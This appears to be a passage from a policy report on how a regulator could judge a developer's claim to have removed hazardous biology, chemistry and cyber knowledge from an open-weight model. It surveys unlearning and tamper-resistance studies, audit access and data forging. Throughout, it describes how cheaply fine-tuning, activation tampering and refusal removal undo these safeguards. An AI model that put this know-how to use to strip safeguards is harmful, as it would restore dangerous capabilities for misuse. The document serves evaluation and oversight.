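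Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights affects the result of an attack would take an enormous amount of computing. TAR therefore treats each attack as a fixed shift in the weights and ignores how that shift depends on the starting weights. This approximation may be one reason the protection works better against some attacks than others.

The choice of training goal mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by training the model to stay as uncertain as possible about the hazardous material after an attack than by training it to maximize the attacker's error. With the uncertainty goal, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step. When the goal was to maximize error, the model learned to make the error spike in the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

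They then attacked the finished models with 26 fine-tuning attacks in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other two subjects. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. In each step, the program processes a batch of examples and then adjusts the weights once. The model was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives WMDP scores in percent, and the scores after attack are averages over all the attacks.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before attack | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
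|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

The attacks removed most of RMU's protection. RMU had lowered the biosecurity score by 39.3 points, and the average attack restored 33.7 of them, or 86 percent. TAR had lowered the score by 42.4 points, and the average attack restored 7.1, or 17 percent. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that with TAR "adversaries cannot remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning".

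TAR also lowered the general knowledge score by 10.6 points on average, while RMU lowered it by about one. TAR was much less effective for refusals than for knowledge. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64 percent of the time with the TAR model and 73 percent of the time with a model that had ordinary refusal training. The TAR model was also noticeably worse at conversation.

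The averages in the table are a poor guide to safety, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. Suppose that 24 of the 26 biosecurity attacks left the score at 32 percent and the other two restored it to 70.5 percent. The average would be (24 × 32 + 2 × 70.5) / 26, or about 35 percent, almost exactly what TAR scored. This example is hypothetical, but Tamirisa and colleagues report that protection varied for certain kinds of attack that differed from those in training. They thought that later work could easily patch such gaps.

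Later in 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-evaluated TAR and similar defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Casper and colleagues cite the paper as finding that safeguards that hold against some forms of tampering fail against others, and that results depend heavily on the tester's choice of settings. They also cite it as finding that fine-tuning can undo even methods built specifically for tamper resistance, and that the methods that survive repeated rounds tend to seriously damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

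TAR's published scores can still be accurate, but they measure only how the model held up against a particular set of attacks, some of which the researchers added after seeing them break earlier versions. Larkfield's two weeks of failed attempts likewise cover only the attacks its engineers tried, and they had less reason than Tamirisa and colleagues to look for ones that would succeed.

### The record of recovery

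Casper and colleagues summarised tests of these defences by people other than their developers. They found that fine-tuning had consistently undone the leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps, and that methods designed to resist tampering had withstood "only around several hundred steps" of fine-tuning at best.

In the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse unlearning. They call the technical safeguards for open-weight models "immature".

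Steps and examples are easy to confuse, which tends to favour the developer. Casper and colleagues note that papers presenting a new defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, which sounds far better than several hundred steps. But each step uses a whole batch of examples, so 300 steps with batches of 16 use 4,800 examples. Part of the apparent gap between developers' claims and outside tests is only a difference in units. If Larkfield says its model withstood 5,000 examples, the authority should ask how many steps that was and how much it cost.

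Governments should worry about how little it costs to undo unlearning. Casper and colleagues estimate that even when a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, far more than any unlearning method has withstood in outside tests, the attack "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". Tamirisa and colleagues and their critics cite nearly the same figure for resistance, several hundred steps, but draw opposite conclusions from it. That figure was a real advance for researchers whose earlier methods had failed almost at once, but it offers almost no protection to a government trying to keep a weapons capability from people willing to spend money on it.

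These prices may understate the cost of recovery on the leading open-weight models, which are much larger than the models with seven or eight billion weights used in most of the experiments. The computing needed for each step grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in use. If recovery costs $50 on a small model, it might cost $5,000 on one that uses a hundred times as many weights, and the attacker would also need much better hardware and the skill to run it. A small organisation could still afford that price.

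The attacker also has to find suitable training material. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. It could range from trivial for anything in a textbook to serious for knowledge that few people have written down. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data can sometimes weaken safeguards unintentionally. A hospital that adapts Larkfield-2 to its own records might make the model less safe without ever knowing it.

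Most of these studies measure recovery with WMDP or a similar benchmark. A model whose score has returned to 65 percent has recovered its textbook knowledge, but nobody has shown that it can help a novice through the practical work of making a weapon. If that makes a recovered score weak evidence of danger, the drop in score that Larkfield's case rests on is equally weak evidence of safety.

Unlearned knowledge can also be recovered without fine-tuning. Another LessWrong post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, tested six unlearning methods by intervening directly on the model's internals. This recovered some of the lost accuracy for four of the methods, including RMU, and 64 percent of it for one of those four, while general knowledge scores stayed flat. The other two methods showed no confirmed recovery. This suggests that in at least some models the knowledge had remained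 in the weights after unlearning, which bears on Larkfield's first premise as well as its second.

In July 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published a consensus statement in Singapore on priorities for AI safety research. It repeats a finding by Casper and colleagues that leading methods withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Stephen Casper was also one of the statement's lead writers, but the contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, who would presumably have objected if they knew of a method that did much better. The statement lists the durable removal of dangerous knowledge from open models as a problem for future research.

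Casper and colleagues offer several possible explanations for why unlearning has been so easy to reverse. Developers may stop too early, since they usually apply these methods briefly at the end of training. Methods that rehearse attacks, like TAR, each rehearse only a narrow class of them. Training after the fact may also have fundamental limits that keep it from deeply removing some kinds of knowledge. The effect of leaving the material out of the training data has lasted longer in comparable tests.

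Another proposal is to teach a model false information about a dangerous procedure instead of making it ignorant, so that a user would get a confident wrong answer. Casper and colleagues report that this approach generalises poorly beyond the exact facts edited, and that changing one belief affects others. It would also put deliberate errors into a public model, which a vaccine laboratory might find harder to work around than gaps in the model's knowledge.

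Unlearning has one advantage over data filtering when users paste the missing documents into the prompt. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which some unlearning methods kept the model from using such documents and filtering did not, presumably because unlearning disrupts the processing of the topic wherever it comes from. Larkfield-2 might therefore be better protected against a pasted document than a model trained on filtered data. But the protection in that experiment was not tamper resistant either, so it would only stop users who don't fine-tune the model first.

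### Sealing the gradient

Researchers have kept proposing sturdier defences in 2026, and others have kept testing them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that defences meant to withstand fine-tuning are vulnerable to simple attacks.

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that unlearning wrongly targets a model's current outputs, because the safety of an open-weight model depends on how readily it would learn forbidden capabilities later. Their alternative, preemptive unlearning, is meant to work even for knowledge the model never had.

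Their argument depends on how fine-tuning changes a model. For every weight, the training program calculates a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. The program then changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. If a weight's gradient is zero, fine-tuning doesn't change it.

A small example adapted from the paper shows why current behaviour can mislead. A model's answer on a forbidden topic is *w* × *g*, where *w* is a weight and *g* is the strength of an internal signal. The attacker wants the answer to be 1. Model A has *w* = 0 and *g* = 1, while model B has *w* = 0 and *g* = 0.1. Both answer 0, so they would look equally safe in any test of behaviour. With the usual squared-error loss, one training step changes *w* by the step size times *g*. With a step size of 0.5, *w* becomes 0.5 in model A and 0.05 in model B, so their answers become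 0.5 and 0.005, a hundredfold difference after the same step.

Li, Wang and colleagues found the same thing in a real model. They took a version of Qwen3.5-2B that had never seen certain facts about invented authors, applied four unlearning methods to it, and then trained each resulting version on the facts. They scored each version from 0 to 1 by how much of an answer's ending it could predict correctly. Low starting scores did not prevent learning. The version treated with RMU rose from 0.032 to 0.257, and the version treated with NPO rose from 0.112 to 0.326.

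Their defence, gradient-sealed unlearning, is meant to make every model resemble model B. Each layer contains many small gates that pass a signal on more or less strongly depending on their input. A gate's response curve rises for positive inputs and flattens out for very negative ones. Where the curve is flat, its slope is close to zero, which shrinks any gradient passing through the gate. In the models they used, the curve is only about a tenth as steep at an input of −4 as at zero.

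The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material and records which gates respond more strongly as it learns. An attacker's training would probably use those gates. The developer then discards the copy and trains the original model so that forbidden material drives the inputs of those gates far below zero. The loss also includes the two usual parts, one to suppress forbidden answers and one to preserve everything else.

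This method did better than existing ones in most comparisons. In the tests on invented authors, it came first or second in 34 of 36 comparisons across six models from the Llama and Qwen families. With the smallest Llama model, the highest score an attacker could reach while keeping the model useful fell from 50 percent without a defence to 28 percent with this one. Sealing would defeat the purpose of open weights if it made models much worse at learning harmless things, but the sealed models could still learn them. After fine-tuning on economics, three of them had almost the same error as undefended models.

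The results for the larger models are less encouraging. When the attacker and defender used different questions about the same authors, the seal did not protect Qwen3.5-9B. After five passes through the data, the attacker's score was 93 percent for the sealed model and 91 percent for the undefended one. In the same setting, the attacker's best score that left the eight-billion-weight Llama model useful was 86 percent with the seal and 54 percent without it. When both sides had the same questions, the seal roughly halved the Qwen model's score, to 45 percent, but a real developer will not know which texts an attacker has. The attacks were not equally strong on every model, so the results do not prove that sealing fails as models grow, but they give no reason to expect it to work on a model the size of Larkfield-2.

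For hazardous knowledge, Li, Wang and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, which already knew the material, with WMDP. These are the scores near the end of the attack:

| Defence | Hazardous biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 43.8 |
| RMU | 34.8 | 32.5 |
| Gradient sealing | 34.1 | 30.2 |

Plain RMU did almost as well. The difference in biology is 0.7 points on a test of 1,273 questions, or nine questions, and each method was run once. RMU did slightly better on the paper's two other biology measures.

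The second is that RMU survived. In the tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, the average attack pushed an RMU model's biosecurity score back up to 65 percent. The comparison is rough because the models and details differ. But other attacks have defeated RMU so often that the most likely explanation for its survival here is that the attack was weak. It ran for 150 steps, less than a third of the length that Tamirisa and colleagues normally used. Passing such a test doesn't show whether a defence is strong.

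Li, Wang and colleagues also measured the gates in one of the small Qwen models after an attack on the invented authors. Sealing had lowered the average slope of the chosen gates from 0.400 to 0.308, and ten passes of the attacker's training raised it to 0.374. The attack therefore reversed about 70 percent of the change, although the sealed model still gave away somewhat less than an undefended one. The researchers describe the remaining effect as residual and not irreversible.

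Their definition of a successful attack leaves out some attacks that would worry a government. An attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90 percent of its general usefulness, because they reason that an attacker who loses more than that might as well train another model. This is sensible for a company that wants a cheap assistant, but someone who wants help with a pathogen may not care if the model gets worse at unrelated subjects.

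The WMDP experiment tested one kind of attack, ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, at one intensity and with one random seed. It did not test longer training, other forms of fine-tuning, or changes to the weights made without training. It also did not test an attacker who knows how the seal works and tries to break it, though anyone who downloads a sealed model can read the paper.

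## What evidence would support a removal claim

Larkfield's submission to the authority contains a few test scores and a sentence about two weeks of failed fine-tuning. An adequate submission would name the capability and the attackers, and show how much of the capability returns at each level of spending. It would also compare the model with one that never learned the material, and test whether the model can give real help.

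### What the submission should contain

If a developer names the capability in advance, it can't adjust the claim to fit the results. Suppose that, after an attack, Larkfield-2 scores 60 percent on questions about one group of pathogens and 28 percent on another. Larkfield could then say that it had only ever claimed to remove knowledge of the second group. Before the decisive tests, the company should therefore file its lists of tasks the model should fail and tasks it should still do, along with the score at which it would admit that the claim had failed.

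The difficulty of recovering a removed capability depends on the attacker, so the submission should state how much money, computing, skill, data and time each assumed attacker has. Otherwise the developer may test against a lone student when the authority is worried about a well-funded group. The submission should also cover attackers who never train the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources than they would need to change its weights. An estimate that covers only fine-tuning could therefore miss the easiest attack.

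A curve of capability against spending prevents the authority from reading failure at one budget as failure at every budget. Larkfield's might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Attacker's spending | Best hazardous biology score, percent |
|---|---|
| $0 | 26 |
| $1,000 | 29 |
| $10,000 | 31 |
| $50,000 | 58 |
| $200,000 | 71 |

If two weeks of the engineers' work cost about $10,000, Larkfield stopped just before the curve turned upwards. Its statement that the score never rose above 31 percent is true but misleading.

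*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report honestly what it takes to recover a missing ability. The researchers trained models of several sizes on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses, and then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences. They counted an ability as recovered when the filtered model matched an unfiltered model of the same size. Because they checked only at intervals, they gave a range for the computing needed instead of a single figure. Larger models needed much more computing to recover, and a model a twentieth the size of the largest needed between a thirtieth and an eightieth as much. But even for the largest model, with three billion weights, full recovery took only 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, at a cost of $47 to $79.

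Those prices cover only computing, for an attacker who already has suitable data. Maiwald and colleagues also assume this when they estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of language models, would cost less than $100. A full submission would include the cost of data and labour.

Curves from two companies are hard to compare if each chose its own attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) criticizes research on tamper resistance for using different attacks, assumptions about attackers and measures of success. It offers a common set of tests, which its creators ran on 21 open-weight models with nine attacks. A common set would help an authority compare two submissions, but it would also give developers a fixed target to train against, so the authority would want some attacks that the developer hasn't seen.

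The submission needs two comparison models. One should still have the capability but hide it behind a weak safeguard. If the attack fails on that model too, the attack is weak, and its failure on Larkfield-2 is not evidence of removal. The gradient-sealing experiment had this problem, because plain RMU withstood the attack almost as well as the new defence did. The other model should never have learned the material. When a score rises after training on hazardous texts, the attacker may have taught the model something new rather than recovered anything, and only the model that never learned the material shows how much of the rise to expect from teaching alone.

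Finally, the submission should include open-ended tasks, because a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of how much practical help a model can give. For one such test, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down laboratory procedures they had used that were unavailable online, and then to introduce errors for the model to diagnose. The best evidence would probably come from a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model. Such a trial takes months, so a company that wants to release its model soon won't run one voluntarily.

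### Testing a model by altering it

Most safety evaluations search for prompts that make the model misbehave, without changing its weights. Testers can't try every prompt, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower limit on what the model can do. Engineers handle a similar problem by testing buildings under loads several times greater than they expect. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) applies this idea to language models by letting the tester change the model itself.

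"Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities" tested 65 models against 11 attacks. Sixty-four were versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, eight from each of eight unlearning methods, saved at different points as the methods suppressed its knowledge of hazardous biology. The other was a published TAR model. Five attacks searched for prompts that would elicit the suppressed knowledge, two disturbed the model's activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three used fine-tuning.

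To rank the methods they calculated

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP biology − drop in general usefulness) / (original WMDP biology − chance)

A perfect method scores 1. The representation rerouting method lowered the WMDP score from 0.70 to 0.26 and general usefulness by about 0.01, so it scores (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or about 0.96. The table shows the best version of each of four of the methods, with WMDP biology scores in percent.

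| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

The best prompt attack on representation rerouting gained two points, whereas tampering gained 40. An authority that saw only the prompt attacks would approve the method with some confidence. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR held up much better, but its conversation score fell from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10, and hardly anyone would want to use such a model.

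Open-weight models need tampering tests, which modify the model itself, because attackers can make the same changes. Che and colleagues examined whether these tests predict how well a model resists prompt attacks that the testers don't know about. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of the supposedly removed capability as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then supplied a prompt attack that it had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Milder changes, such as deleting weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, recovered less, but the amount they recovered tended to correlate with the success of prompt attacks.

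So a tester can set a rough upper limit on how well some attacks will work without having seen them. But the unseen attacks were prompts, which are usually weaker than fine-tuning, and nothing in the results suggests that today's fine-tuning attacks can set such a limit for next year's. All 65 models also came from the same original, so the pattern might differ for models built from another.

### How the danger grows with size

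Developers may be tempted to run expensive tests on a small model and apply the result to its larger sibling. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* gives a reason not to. Its researchers took Llama and Qwen models with between half a billion and 405 billion weights and estimated each model's "effective dangerous capability" as

accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

They calculated this with the model's safeguards in place and again after removing them. The difference is the safety gap.

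In the Llama family, accuracy on hazardous biology rose from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests, but some complied with up to 95 percent once the safeguards were removed. If accuracy is multiplied by compliance, the smallest model would score 0.52 at 95 percent compliance and the largest 0.81. With safeguards in place, nearly all the models scored below 0.05, whatever their size, so testing them as released would have made the largest look about as safe as the smallest.

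The measure is crude because a model that knew nothing but always complied would get 0.25 by guessing. The researchers also warn that it may overestimate the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in WMDP. They studied refusals rather than unlearning, so their results don't show whether removed knowledge becomes easier or harder to restore as models grow, but they do show that more is at stake with larger models. Larkfield would therefore need to attack the full-size Larkfield-2.

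Multiple-choice tests can miss damage that fine-tuning does to a model's answers. After the models were fine-tuned to remove refusals, their multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, but a grader typically rated their answers to ordinary trivia questions 10 to 30 points lower. So an attacker may end up with a worse assistant than the WMDP score suggests. Larkfield couldn't count on this damage, though, because another way of removing refusals, which involved no training, left the quality of the answers almost unchanged.

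### The gpt-oss tests

OpenAI's work before it released gpt-oss in August 2025 is the best-documented attempt by a large developer to test an open-weight model as an attacker might modify it. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who can't afford to build a comparable model from scratch. That leaves a narrower range of budgets than one might think. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours. At $4 an hour that is $8.4 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments.

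The company then simulated an attack using its own best training methods. It trained one version of the larger model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's abilities. It trained a second version to be as good as possible at biology while using a web browser, and a third to solve hacking challenges.

The biology version scored one point higher than o3, the closed model OpenAI used for comparison, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. The hacking version came within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level challenges. No model, including this one, completed a realistic attack on a simulated network without hints.

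OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered models did not reach the company's "High" level of capability, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Much of that conclusion rested on one test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methodology and noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations. The test had 108 questions, few enough that luck alone can easily move a score near 50 percent by nine points in either direction. OpenAI responded by adding a second troubleshooting test, with procedures nobody could find online, and every model fell short of the expert threshold on that one too.

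The outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. The review clearly improved the tests. But OpenAI never published clear criteria for deciding that a model is "High", which was one of METR's urgent requests. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. Readers of the published scores therefore can't tell what score would have stopped the release.

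METR also points out that a biology start-up with more money than the assumed attacker might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate work and publish the result, which others could then misuse. The review did not cover this case.

None of this was evidence of removal. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. When it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been cut in the same way, the two did about equally well on biology. OpenAI concluded that the cut had made no substantial difference. It also acknowledged that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents it had filtered out. OpenAI did not test this, but Larkfield would have to.

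The decision to release was based instead on a comparison with other open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already there, which depends on what other companies have released. SecureBio had found the altered model generally better than DeepSeek's R1. Partway through the work, Alibaba and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released two stronger open models. OpenAI found in follow-up comparisons that these were competitive with its own, which reduced the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss.

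The small increases allowed by repeated comparisons of this kind can add up to a large one. Suppose the best open model scores 40 percent on some dangerous task and a regulator allows any release that raises the best score by no more than two points. Fifteen permitted releases could then raise it to 70 percent. OpenAI itself warned about this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

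### How many failed attempts are enough?

Larkfield's main evidence is that its engineers tried to restore the capability and failed. The weight such failures deserve depends on what is at stake.

Suppose that publishing Larkfield-2 would bring benefits worth $50 million, and that the misuse the authority fears would do $5 billion of harm, 100 times as much. If *p* is the probability that publication leads to this harm, the expected value in millions of dollars is

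50 − *p* × 5,000

This is positive only if *p* is below 1 percent. The numbers are invented, but whenever the harm would be 100 times the benefit, release is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 1 percent.

Suppose each attempt to restore the capability succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If *r* were 1 percent, 299 attempts would all fail only about 5 percent of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). After about 300 straight failures, Larkfield could therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 1 percent. If its engineers made 20 attempts in their two weeks and all failed, they could say with the same confidence only that the rate is below 14 percent.

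Even 300 failures would not show that the release passes the authority's test, because the test concerns *p*, the chance that the release leads to harm, and the failures are evidence about *r*, the chance that one attempt succeeds. If 100 people each make one attempt and each has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Larkfield would need about 30,000 failures to show that this chance is below 1 percent.

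The authority could also need less evidence, because anyone who restores the capability still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. If only one recovery in 20 led to the harm, the authority could tolerate a 20 percent chance of recovery, and about 1,340 failed recovery attempts would be enough. However, the one-in-20 figure would itself need evidence, and it is much harder to estimate than anything in a fine-tuning experiment.

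These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but they aren't, because engineers at one company share training, tools and blind spots. If they try 30 variations of each of ten methods, and each method works either in all its variations or in none, their 300 attempts amount to only ten. Ten failures show that the success rate is below 26 percent, not that it is below 1 percent. There is some evidence that attacks overlap in this way. When Che and colleagues analysed how well their 11 attacks worked across the 65 models, three underlying patterns accounted for 89 percent of the variation.

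Attackers also study their failures and change their approach, whereas an engineer running a planned series of tests makes the 40th attempt in much the same way as the first. Because attackers share what they learn, a thousand people trying separately can work much like one very persistent attacker with a thousand times the resources. Once one of them restores the removed capability, the others need only download the modified model.

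The tools for restoring a removed capability improve while the published weights stay the same. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes tests of whether AI agents can recreate biology software from the limited information its developers made public, and AISI expects the agents to get better at it. Similar agents could presumably do much of the skilled labour of restoring a capability. If the cost of recovery halved every year, a minimum of $150,000 would fall to about $19,000 after three years. Anyone submitting a claim should therefore state how long their figure is meant to hold and what progress it assumes.

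Collecting more failed attempts to recover the removed knowledge is a poor way to support a removal claim. At $5,000 an attempt, 300 attempts would cost $1.5 million and 30,000 would cost $150 million, and the attempts would still overlap. Comparing the model with a twin that never learned the material can provide stronger evidence. If every method that Larkfield tries works no faster on Larkfield-2 than on the twin, there is reason to think that nothing useful remains in the weights for an untried method to find, whereas failed attempts alone may only reflect the attackers' limits. The authority would still have to ask how much it costs to teach the twin the material, and that cost will fall too.

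### Who should have to prove it

If the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Larkfield might say that the authority should show the model is dangerous before it interferes. This is a reasonable principle, because governments generally have to justify restrictions and wrongful refusals do damage that nobody sees. For example, a laboratory might find a vaccine a year later than it would have with a better model.

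The case for putting the burden on the developer starts from the fact that it can't take the weights back. This means that even a release that passes the test may be worth postponing. In the $50 million example, if the authority puts the chance of harm at 0.8 percent, releasing now has an expected value of 50 − 40 = $10 million. Suppose a six-month delay would cost $5 million in lost benefits and would reveal whether a practical recovery method exists. The authority would then refuse the release in the 0.8 percent of cases where it would have led to harm and collect $45 million in the rest, for an expected value of about $44.6 million. Even if the delay exposed the danger only half the time, waiting would be worth about $25 million.

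The calculation holds only if someone tests the model during the six months. Otherwise, the delay wastes $5 million. This supports making the developer pay for specific tests by a deadline, but it does not justify leaving an application unreviewed.

Larkfield also has the model, the training records and the engineers, none of which the authority has, and it will profit from the release. If the authority had to prove danger, the company would do best by testing as little as possible. Özcan and colleagues call each new open-weight model "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". That is a little unfair to developers that test their models, but the public does bear the risk when developers don't.

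Critics of a demanding standard can reply that no existing safeguard meets it. They are right about current unlearning methods, since Casper and colleagues found that fine-tuning consistently undoes them. If every submission is bound to fail, the critics say, the authority has banned powerful open models without admitting it. Governments also allow closed models, which don't meet the standard either.

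The comparison with closed models is the weaker half of this reply. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of one of OpenAI's closed models in the three weeks before its release in November. With the external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading safety screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. OpenAI could have made the same repair after the release, but a developer can't repair copies of open weights that people have already downloaded, so it is reasonable to ask for better evidence before releasing them.

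The charge that the standard is a hidden ban is more serious. The standard applies only when a developer relies on removal, meaning the model would be too dangerous to publish without it. OpenAI released gpt-oss without relying on removal, but fewer models will be safe enough to release that way as capabilities improve. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI expected that even small open models might reach its "High" level if progress continued at a similar rate. At that point, a standard that nobody can meet would keep the most capable models closed, and a government that adopts one should say so.

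Even if no method can yet show that a capability is gone for good, the authority should not accept weaker evidence. It would learn nothing new about the model by lowering the standard until some method passes. It would do better to record the removal claim as unproven and ask the developer for other grounds for release. Larkfield's own tests showed that its model was capable enough to matter, so it can't argue otherwise, but it could try to show that an equally helpful model is already freely available.

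## Who could check a removal claim, and with what access

However good Larkfield's submission is, the authority has only the company's word that its engineers ran the tests as described. Third-party verification, in which an independent body tests the claim, would address this. How much that body can find out depends mainly on the access Larkfield gives it.

### Levels of access

The simplest arrangement is to let outsiders question the model and read its answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this black-box access. They contrast it with white-box access to the weights and the model's internal workings, and with "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and internal test results. For a removal claim, it also matters whether a checker who has the weights may train them. That makes four levels of access,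 which correspond to the four things a developer might mean by "removed".

| What the checker gets | What the checker can do | What the checker can test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Ask questions and search for revealing prompts | Whether the model shows the capability |
| The weights, without permission to train them | Read the activations for traces of the knowledge | Whether any known reading reveals it |
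| The weights, with permission to fine-tune | Attack the model and add up the cost | Whether recovery costs at least a stated amount |
| The training data and logs as well | See what the developer left out, and inspect or build a comparison model | Whether recovery costs as much as teaching a model that never learned the material |

A checker who can only query a model can't tell whether it lacks knowledge or still has it but doesn't show it in its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. They record that Google, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, said there would always be better methods than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Weights are not source code, but for removal claims the evidence suggests that access to them reveals more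 than testing inputs and outputs does. Che and colleagues usually recovered more of the removed knowledge by tampering with the model than by prompting it.

A developer can allow fine-tuning without handing over the file by running the checker's training jobs on its own servers. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say that the deepest access is suitable when the decision to deploy a model depends on the evaluation's result. Larkfield's case fits that description.

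Companies usually resist such access because the weights might leak, but that objection is weak here because Larkfield plans to publish the weights next month. The objection becomes strong if the authority refuses the release, because a leak of the checker's copy would then amount to the release it refused. Larkfield also has a fair interest in protecting its training data and methods, which stay private even after the weights are published.

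Some of that private information would be very useful to a checker. Charnock and colleagues list the share of dual-use text in the training data, estimates of how much of it got past the filters, and supervised searches of the data. For a model like Larkfield-2, the forget set would show which topics the company tried to remove, and so which it may have missed.

### Why the final weights cannot prove deletion

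Suppose a hospital asks a company to delete a patient's records from a model, and the company says it has retrained the model without them. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can confirm this from the final weights, because different data can produce the same weights.

A company could train on one set of records and say it had used another, because different records can change a model's weights in the same way. Each training step moves the weights according to the average gradient of a batch of records. In a model with one weight, for example, two records with gradients of 2 and 4 have an average of 3, and so do two records with gradients of 1 and 5, so either pair would move the weight by the same amount.

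A training log, which lists the batches and the weights after each step, doesn't prove removal either. The company holds the log and can replace the batch containing the patient's data with one without that data that gives nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

Real models have a gradient for every weight, so an exact match is unlikely, but large batches make near matches easy because averages settle down. If the gradients have a total variance of σ², the average over a batch of *b* random examples lies within a distance ε of the overall mean with a probability of at least

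1 − σ² / (*b* × ε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 90 percent for a batch of 1,000 and 99 percent for a batch of 10,000. Two batches that are each within 0.1 of the mean are within 0.2 of each other. Thudi and colleagues tested forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, they could replace a batch containing the image to be deleted and get weights within about 0.000001 of the originals.

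They conclude that a company can only show that it followed a suitable procedure, and only if outsiders can inspect the procedure.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reply that a checker can catch today's forgeries by recomputing steps from the log. Repeating a step on different hardware gives slightly different numbers, but the errors from forging are often several orders of magnitude larger. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds a mathematical limit on the share of possible data that could serve as a forgery, and the limit shrinks as the checker tolerates less error. Both are good defenses of logs, but they don't help a checker who has only the final weights, because that checker has no steps to recompute.

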